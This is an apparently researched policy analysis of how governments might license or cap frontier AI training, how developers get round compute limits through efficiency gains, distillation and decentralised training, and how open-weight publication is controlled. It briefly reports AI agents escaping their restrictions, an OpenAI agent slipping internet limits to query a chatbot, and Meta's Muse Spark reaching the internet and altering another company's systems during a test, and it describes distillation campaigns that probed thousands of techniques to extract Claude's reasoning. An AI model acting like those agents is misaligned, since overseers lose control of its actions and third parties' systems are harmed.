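The standard academic case for licensing is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. They identify three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to make a released model reliably safe, and models spread quickly. They first propose safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that regulators can see what companies are doing. They then consider licensing as one way to enforce the standards. They discuss it mainly for deployment and more tentatively for development, and they warn that it could slow innovation or let companies capture their regulator. Citing the paper as a demand for permits before training overstates its certainty.

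US politicians have considered both forms. Under a framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King, developers would have given notice of development and obtained a licence before deployment. The proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have required developers of the largest models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or deployment. Neither proposal became law.

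The bills now under discussion would mostly let the government intervene later. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would allow it to halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News International. A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on developers, and override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would override state laws for three years. A federal law might therefore replace some of the state duties before it adds anything new.

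Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model's development or use. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" on X but said it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

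Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists them in detail. Developers would have to assess risks when they start to train a new frontier model, when they start to use it internally, and before they release it. Authorities could block training if the model posed an unacceptable risk or if the developer's safeguards fell short of the standard for the model's level of capability. This would be a strong power, though developers would not have to wait for a permit before each training run. Another principle is a delay of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successor.

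Amodei's essay came too late for the Congress then sitting to act on it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for rules on frontier models, but describes the rules' scope and timing as uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

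In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that regulation be triggered by a company's very large spending on AI research and development, rather than by a model. Regulators would look at how those companies behave across all their work.

One reason to regulate developers rather than individual models is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. Developers can improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each answer, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which some cheap improvements after pre-training raised performance more than a twentyfold increase in training compute would. Another reason is that a law that examines one model at a time will tend to miss many company practices a regulator should care about, such as who can copy the weights, how staff report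 a problem, and what experiments the company runs on models it never sells.

A spending test could miss a dangerous specialised model, which a small company could build for very little money. The law journal article cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours after researchers set it to search for them. Revenue is a worse test than spending, because a new laboratory with billions from investors may have no sales. The heavier duties in SB 53 have this weakness. To avoid it, Anthropic's framework of June 2026 covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. This combination seems better than either test alone for general-purpose models, and a separate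 rule could cover biological models.

### Safety cases during training

A safety case is the most developed proposal for what a developer would have to show in order to train a model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied it to developing a model, including training, as well as to deploying one.

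OpenAI took up the idea on 28 September 2026, after its agents had repeatedly got past the restrictions on them. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for "structured safety documentation" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. During such a run, a model often has tools and some access to other computers, so it can do damage before its release. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft.

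卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* summarises OpenAI's guidelines, which would work roughly as follows. The training team explains how it has discouraged bad behaviour, isolated the model and arranged to monitor it. A colleague from outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, to which the team must reply. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist are among the senior reviewers, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

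On paper, this resembles a licensing procedure, except that the same company is both applicant and authority. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that it would be enough but thinks full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead of where we are today". A legislature could make it a real licensing procedure by giving one of the vetoes to an outside regulator. OpenAI does not say who should impose the requirement.

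### Caps and bans

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic if anyone builds it soon. The team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allows runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only under monitoring. Further training of an existing model would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Anyone who owns more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

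These numbers are low. The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The example model from earlier, with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, would use six times the compute at which the ban starts. The limit on chips is small because the limit on training is low. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves inspectors plenty of time, but they would reach 10²² in only 18 days. A Chinese company can rent 750 H100s without triggering the US remote-access rule, and these would reach 10²⁴ in about 39 days.

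Such a cap does not require anyone to predict what a model will be able to do. It also forbids a great deal of harmless work, which the team accepts because it thinks the alternative may be extinction. A reader who thinks the danger is much lower will find the proposal far out of proportion, however it is drafted. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead want to outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Such a ban targets the right systems but leaves open how anyone would know, before or during training, that a model was about to become superintelligent.

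In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders propose a limit on capability that rises with progress in safety. Developers would pass each successive threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The proposal would measure capability largely by perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a passage. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects important new abilities when this figure falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, but Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he set no first limit and no date.

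A loss averaged over tokens depends on how a model splits text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their scores are 0.8 and 0.625. The first then appears to be short of Pachocki's range and the second past it. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, but companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

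### Is training the right stage?

The main reason to act at this stage is that rules about release can come too late. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented this. A thief could also copy a trained model's file before its release. Only tens of developers can carry out the largest training runs, so a regulator could identify them all.

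Competition strengthens the case for regulating large training runs by law, because a law would bind every developer in its jurisdiction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August while it tested smaller ones. Anthropic has postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. So developers can delay a run when they want to, but OpenAI complains that it bears the burden without knowing whether its rivals meet similar standards.

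However, nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it exists. Training compute predicts the average error in a model's predictions quite well, but particular abilities can arrive suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. An official who receives an application for a run larger than any before it has no model to test. Some researchers reply that these jumps partly reflect all-or-nothing scoring. They are right, but a sudden jump in complete successes still matters if the task is breaking into a power station.

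A better reply is to base the licence on what officials can check at each stage. Before training, they can check whether the developer has secured its computers, can monitor its agents and can stop the run. They can judge the model itself at intervals during training, once there is something to test. A licence to train would then closely resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's regulation of companies, with checkpoints added. It would still miss an ability that testers failed to look for, or one that the model hid from them. A fixed compute threshold would also need regular revision, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

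Another objection is that regulation protects the companies that already lead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that regulation for laboratories with many lawyers lets those laboratories write the rules and shut everyone else out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article, quotes him with approval, but the point does not depend on the outlet's politics, since Anthropic did draft a bill to regulate itself.

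High thresholds address part of this objection. The rules would never apply to a start-up that builds products on other companies' models, and a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can also afford legal help. The objection is stronger against licences than against disclosure, because a regulator that can refuse an application can also delay a challenger for months while the leading companies keep selling. Le Pogam also worries about who would supervise officials with the power to stop a model. Anthropic's draft requires a judge's order, which protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but the draft's standard of imminent catastrophe would make the power almost useless at the start of a training run.

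Foreign developers are the hardest problem for a national licence. The United States cannot license a training run in China, and the EU can act against a foreign company mainly when it offers a model in Europe. Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most in normal circumstances, so a six-week delay could use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of it. He wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips and seek an agreement with China, so that American restraint does not hand over the lead. The argument is reasonable, but it makes a domestic licence depend on the chip controls working. MIRI proposes binding both countries by treaty, which would remove the problem if they signed and let inspectors in. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", CNA reports, so neither a strict US licence nor a joint cap looks likely while he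 is in office.

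## How developers get round limits on training

Governments define limits on training in terms of chips or operations, but they worry about what the finished model can do. A developer can reach the same capability with less compute by using better methods, training on a stronger model's answers or improving a model it already has. It can also split a training run across sites that are each too small to attract attention. Much of this breaks no rule on training, and better methods eventually spread to every developer, including those not trying to get round the limits.

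### Cheaper training

Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each computing operation, for example by changing a model's architecture or choosing its training data more carefully. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that such gains make the view of chips as a permanent chokepoint outdated. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it credits with saving compute through better memory management and synthetic data.

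The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year, and how much this matters depends on how fast it falls. Estimates vary enormously. One is about threefold a year, and another is about sixfold, with a wide range on either side. For a developer that is catching up by reproducing a capability somebody else has already shown, estimates run from 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

Suppose the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the level at which California's law applies, will take 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ after t years. It will fit into a run of 10²⁵ FLOP once gᵗ reaches 10, so:

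t = log 10 ÷ log g

The last column of the table assumes a cluster of about 750 H100s, the most a Chinese company can rent abroad without a licence under the US remote-access rule, again at 40% utilisation.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after one year | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Time until 750 H100s can do it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 25 months | 40 months |
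| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 15 months | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 months | 16 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 months | 11 months |

A legislature could keep up with the slowest rate by revising the compute threshold every year or two, but at the fastest rate the threshold would be wrong by a factor of ten before most legislatures had finished debating it. President Biden's order set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023. Even the slow rate, a threefold gain each year, would reduce the compute needed for the same performance to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, well below the EU's threshold.

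The higher rates apply to followers because, unlike the leader, they can read published research, start from somebody else's open weights, train on a stronger model's answers (distillation) and skip ideas known to fail. The catch-up estimates therefore already include some distillation, so adding it to the 60-fold figure would count some of it twice.

In Epoch AI's table of models, the apparent saving in training compute depends heavily on which models are compared. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results. xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, scored 147 after an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 86 times as much. But OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with only about 11 times as much compute as K2.5, so the gap between K2.5 and Grok 4 probably reflects xAI's inefficiency as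 much as Moonshot's progress. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for both American models speculative, and the margins of error on all three scores overlap.

The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* reports a more modest claim from Moonshot itself, that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as the company's previous generation. If that means K2, released a year before K3, the yearly gain is about 2.5-fold, close to the threefold estimate. If it means K2.5, released only six months before K3, the yearly gain is about sixfold.

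All this makes a threshold less reliable as a marker of a fixed level of danger. It has less effect on a threshold meant to identify the leading developers, because they also benefit from better methods and still do the largest training runs.

### Distillation

Just Security, a US law and policy site, argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency came partly from American models as well as from engineering.

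To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many tasks, saves the answers, throws out the bad ones and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. Written-out reasoning is more useful than a bare answer because it gives the weaker model steps to imitate. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's answers during reinforcement learning. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that the method is legitimate. Anthropic objects to developers that do it secretly, against its terms of service and through fake accounts.

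In that February report, Anthropic said three Chinese developers had carried out more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named seven developers and gave counts for five, totalling about 190 million exchanges.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
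|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | None |

The periods differ too much for a fair ranking, and better detection may explain part of the increase. Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, saving at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls, but it isn't the only accuser. Just Security reports that OpenAI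 told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions.

The training itself takes relatively little compute. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 useful tokens, a figure chosen for illustration, they would total about 300 billion tokens. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on all of them would take 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a week on 750 H100s. That is 3% of the compute needed to pre-train the same model on 10 trillion tokens. MIRI's proposed limit on further training, 10²³ FLOP, would rule out this run, but training the same model on February's 16 million exchanges would use less than a fifth of the limit.

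Anthropic nevertheless argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because doing it at scale takes advanced chips. This is partly right, since the student model must already be capable and reinforcement learning takes much more compute than imitation. But Anthropic weakened the argument in its September report by saying that distillation brings significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The argument is also convenient, because it never counts strong Chinese models as evidence against the controls.

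The same report describes a safety problem that a compute threshold would miss. In Anthropic's experiments, a model distilled from a leading model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little on those subjects, and the original's safeguards did not carry over.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign' to Distill AI* reports that the White House accused China of such a campaign in an April memo. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, wrote that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. CyberScoop quotes his claim that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for the purpose. According to VOA Chinese (2026), he also said that Moonshot had obtained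 servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, possibly for training. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions on 21 July.

Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation. China's Commerce Ministry said that the accusation lacked evidence and ignored the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases, and that American companies distil Chinese models too. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the ministry's reply as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*.

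A developer can distil another model during the last stage of training, which weakens the ministry's point about timing. Fable could hardly have shaped the whole of a model that came out so soon afterwards, but it could have been used in that last stage. Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

However, there is little public evidence that Moonshot distilled Fable to make K3. The September report accuses Moonshot of copying reasoning from Claude, but it names Opus rather than Fable and does not mention K3. The only attempt to distill Fable that Anthropic describes was by Z.AI. It therefore seems likely that Moonshot distilled Claude, but the claim about Fable and K3 rests on information the White House has not published. Neither claim establishes how much distillation contributed to K3. Even if Moonshot copied millions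 of answers, most of K3's performance could still come from the company's own pre-training.

The US government is not trying to stop all distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. Officials therefore have to prove who sent the requests and what permission they had, mostly by relying on the records of the company that received them.

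### What blocking distillation achieves

Anthropic bans accounts, blocks requests that look like attempts to extract training data, and demands proof of identity from suspicious customers. Claude now also gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes saved answers less useful for training.

Bans alone don't stop a determined developer. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Another developer sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude refused the vast majority, but a few worked, and the developer built a larger campaign on those. Blocking accounts also doesn't stop developers from buying conversations that middlemen have already recorded. SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from data vendors.

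Stronger safeguards seem to protect the model that has them. Z.AI tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but gave up when it found that the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. One company's safeguards can therefore shift the copying to an older model or a competitor's, which leaves the copier with a worse result. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. Limiting who can use a model looks like the better protection, but it reduces the developer's sales, and most companies won't accept that for their main product.

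### Gains after the main run

A developer that doesn't use another company's model can still improve its own after pre-training by fine-tuning it, applying reinforcement learning, letting it reason for longer or giving it tools such as a code editor.

Epoch AI's figures suggest how much scores can rise with little or no change in training compute. It estimates that Z.AI's GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 used the same training compute, 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but GLM-4.7, released three months later, scored three points higher. DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 and its V3.2 of December differ by about 5% in compute and by four points in score, which is half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The uncertainty on each score is larger than these differences, so a single pair is weak evidence.

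The law journal article on compute thresholds discussed in the previous section cites cheap improvements that help a model more than a twentyfold increase in training compute would. With them, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold, could match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, at least on the tasks they improve.

Longer reasoning is even harder to count, because it happens when somebody uses the model. A 100,000-token chain of reasoning from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or one part in 300 million of the training compute in the running example. This compute does not count towards any training threshold, although reasoning at this length becomes expensive to provide for millions of users.

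A company can make these improvements to a model that another company trained. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, an American coding company, used one of Moonshot's Kimi models to help build its Composer 2 agent. Thinking Machines, another American company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. A limit on large training runs would have applied to Moonshot in both cases, but probably not to Cursor or Thinking Machines.

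### Training over many small sites

In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, so they sit in one place with very fast connections. Decentralised training is designed to work across several sites without such fast connections between them. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for many steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of how its weights have changed. The sites combine the summaries and continue training from the result.

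The speed of the connections between sites limits how well developers can train one model across several of them. A model with 72 billion weights takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and sending that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes. Doing so after every training step would leave the chips idle nearly all the time. Compressing the update a hundredfold cuts the time to about 12 seconds, which is practical if the sites send updates only once every few dozen steps. This makes training somewhat less efficient, and each site still needs enough hardware to train a full copy of the model.

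The largest documented run of this kind appears to be the one for Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is roughly 1/12 of the compute used for Kimi K2.5, 1/200 of California's threshold and 1/1,000 of Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4.

Decentralised training does not yet threaten a rule aimed at the largest models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need about 1,800 sites with 16 H100s each, even if they lost nothing to slow connections. Decentralised training is a much bigger problem for a low cap such as MIRI's. A hundred sites of this size could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days under the same assumption, and each would be just small enough to avoid the requirement to keep its chips in a monitored facility. Organising a hundred hidden sites would still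 be difficult, and projects that recruit strangers over the internet cannot be secret.

### How far behind the followers are

One measure of the combined effect is how long other developers take to match the best models. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index. In October 2025, it had put the gap at three months and seven points. The difference between the two estimates is too small to show a trend.

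The lag is longer on cyber tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at four to seven months in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in October, when Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture.

A lag in months is the time since a closed model first reached the score that an open model has now. It doesn't measure how long the open model will take to reach today's best score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, when GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index. That matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. Epoch AI's two measures don't match closely either. Its eight-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5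 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI more than eight months.

Public benchmarks may also understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. By that estimate, a four-month gap would be closer to eight months. The article also cautions that open models can look weaker on private tests than they are, because outside companies sometimes run them badly.

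Results for Moonshot's K3 are also mixed. Sharma (2026) says in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that independent measures put it within one generation of the leading American models. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 generally beats GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on Moonshot's own benchmarks, but not Fable 5. Ji and Pedone report in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that Moonshot admits K3's user experience is noticeably worse than that of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

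### What the lag says about limits on training

The four-month figure doesn't measure how much US chip controls delay Chinese developers, because it compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese developers with everyone else. Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some of theirs. Nobody knows what the lag would have been without the controls. It might have been zero, or Chinese developers might have trailed anyway for lack of money or experience.

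The figure also comes from a period when Chinese companies could rent large Nvidia clusters abroad. Controls with such a large gap did not keep Chinese developers far behind. The short lag is weak evidence of what will happen once the gap closes, and the reported delays at Moonshot and Z.AI are too recent and uncertain to settle the question.

Supporters of compute limits can fairly reply that, even with methods that need less compute, some developer still has to build the leading model first. The largest runs still need very large clusters, and no documented decentralised run comes near that scale. Better methods don't remove the advantage of a large cluster, because the developer with the most chips can use the same methods on a larger run. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so on its own it will not usually take a developer past the leader. Moonshot's reported use of GB300 chips,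 if Kratsios is right, also suggests that the company thought it needed advanced hardware.

The reply shows that limits on large clusters can affect who leads, but not that they can keep a capability away from everyone else for long. As long as American companies keep training larger models and selling access to them, Chinese developers will have something to copy and proof of what is possible. A cap that also bound the leaders would stop the supply of larger models to copy. Efficiency would still improve, but probably at closer to the threefold or sixfold rate than the 60-fold one, since there would be no leader to catch up with.

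The value of a national limit therefore depends on whether a delay of several months is useful. In cybersecurity it could be, if software companies used the time to find and fix flaws with the better models first. They would have to work quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet shipped to users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

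## Controlling the decision to publish weights

Publication is the last stage at which a government can keep a model from spreading by persuading or stopping a single company. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in support of open weights with many other signatories, concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

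### Four ways to intervene

A government could start by requiring developers to test a model and hand over the results before publishing its weights. The tests might measure, for example, how well the model breaks into computer networks. They have to be stricter than tests for a hosted model. A hosted model that refuses to write malware may be safe enough, because its host can keep the refusals in place. People who download a model can train it to stop refusing, so testers need to know what it can do without refusals. One way to find out is to train a copy to comply with every request and test that.

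Under an approval system, the developer would also have to wait for officials to agree. A permit to publish avoids the main problem with a permit to train, because the model already exists and officials can examine it. They could still miss a dangerous ability, and after publication it would be too late to correct the mistake.

Export controls treat giving a model's weights to a foreigner as an export that needs a licence. Public download sites serve almost every country, so a licence requirement that covered publication would also stop a developer from publishing for users at home.

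Liability can discourage careless publication without requiring developers to get a permit. A court would make a developer pay if it carelessly published a model that somebody then used to cause foreseeable harm, so the developer would have a reason to weigh the risk itself. But a victim would have to show which model the attacker used, which is difficult if modified versions are hard to trace. The damage could also exceed everything the developer owns, and a US court would struggle to collect from a company in Beijing. Liability therefore suits large domestic developers better than small or foreign ones.

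### The export control on closed weights

The United States first restricted the export of model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the rule added ECCN 4E091 to the export control list to cover the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would refuse a licence by default, but companies based in a group of favoured countries could receive the weights without one if they stored them securely.

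The control also applied to models that foreigners trained abroad. According to the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), it covered weights produced in foreign data centres that used controlled US chips, including fine-tuned or compressed versions. A French company that trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips could have needed a US licence to send the weights to Brazil.

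The government would have controlled a private transfer of the file to a single foreign data centre, but the developer could have published the same file without a licence. The entry applied only to closed weights, and the rule's security guidelines for data centres ended with a statement that they did not "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

Under the rule, a company that published a model's weights could also free its competitors' closed models from export control. A developer could ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to confirm that its closed model was exempt because it was trained with less compute than a closed model would typically need to match the best published model's average score on common benchmarks. If the best open-weight model performed as well as a typical closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained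 with 2 × 10²⁶ would have been exempt, even though it was above the original threshold.

This approach follows US export law, which mostly exempts published information. Information counts as published once the public can get it and freely pass it on. Requiring a licence for material that a foreign government can already download would achieve very little. This reasoning justifies exempting copies of a model that is already public, but not its first publication, when refusing a licence could still make a difference. Exempting first publication makes more sense as a way to avoid a constitutional dispute over free speech.

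The weights control never had much effect. The congressional auditor GAO gives 15 May 2025 as the main compliance date, but the bureau announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 rescinded it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the bureau can still tell an individual company by letter that it needs a licence, and that it did so in June 2026 for two of Anthropic's hosted models. Such a letter can prevent the release of weights only if it arrives before the developer publishes them.

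### What the federal review exempts

The US government now relies mainly on voluntary review. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the National Security Agency will use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance for new models.

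By 3 August the administration had finalised a framework for the review, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and officials presented it to AI companies the next day. The press then seemed to give three different accounts of an exemption for open weights. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that it covered open models made by US companies. A Bloomberg story, published in The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, said it covered Chinese models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, described an exemption for open-weight models as a class.

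These accounts are compatible because the framework reportedly defines its scope by what it includes. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) relays US press reports that the review covers only closed, proprietary US models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities. That description excludes open-weight models, wherever their developers are based.

| Type of model | Does the framework reportedly ask for a test before release? |
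|---|---|
| Closed US model with state-of-the-art cyber ability | Yes, but the developer may decline |
| Other closed US model | No |
| US open-weight model | No |
| Chinese open-weight model | No |
| Chinese closed model | No, because the review covers only US models |

The answer still depends on anonymous sources. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had not published the framework by September. Developers and officials may also disagree about which abilities are state of the art. The exemption may not last, since, by Xinhua's account, open-weight models that make a leap in capability could be reviewed later.

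The review is voluntary, so developers could legally publish weights without the exemption, but the exemption relieves them of political pressure. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the programme voluntary in name only, since the government can threaten uncooperative companies with export controls. MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar at Georgetown, attributes the exemption partly to a lobbying campaign by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association. The campaign opposed suggestions from some officials to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation.

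MacCarthy uses Meta's Muse Spark to illustrate what the exemption leaves out. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured its system, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should excuse version 1.2 from the tests that version 1.1 needs. He is right in principle, but the example overstates the exemption's effect. Ramkumar's sources thought that Meta might not have to submit its closed models either, because they might not be capable enough.

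Open-weight models tend to trail closed ones by several months, so officials may already have tested similar abilities in a closed model. This is a better defence of the exemption, but a test of one model is poor evidence about another from a different developer. Officials also need to know how an open-weight model behaves after users have removed its safeguards, which a review of a hosted model may never examine. The exemption therefore gives less scrutiny to open-weight releases, even though nobody can undo them.

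### Whether weights are speech

A law requiring permission to publish weights would face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all, but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

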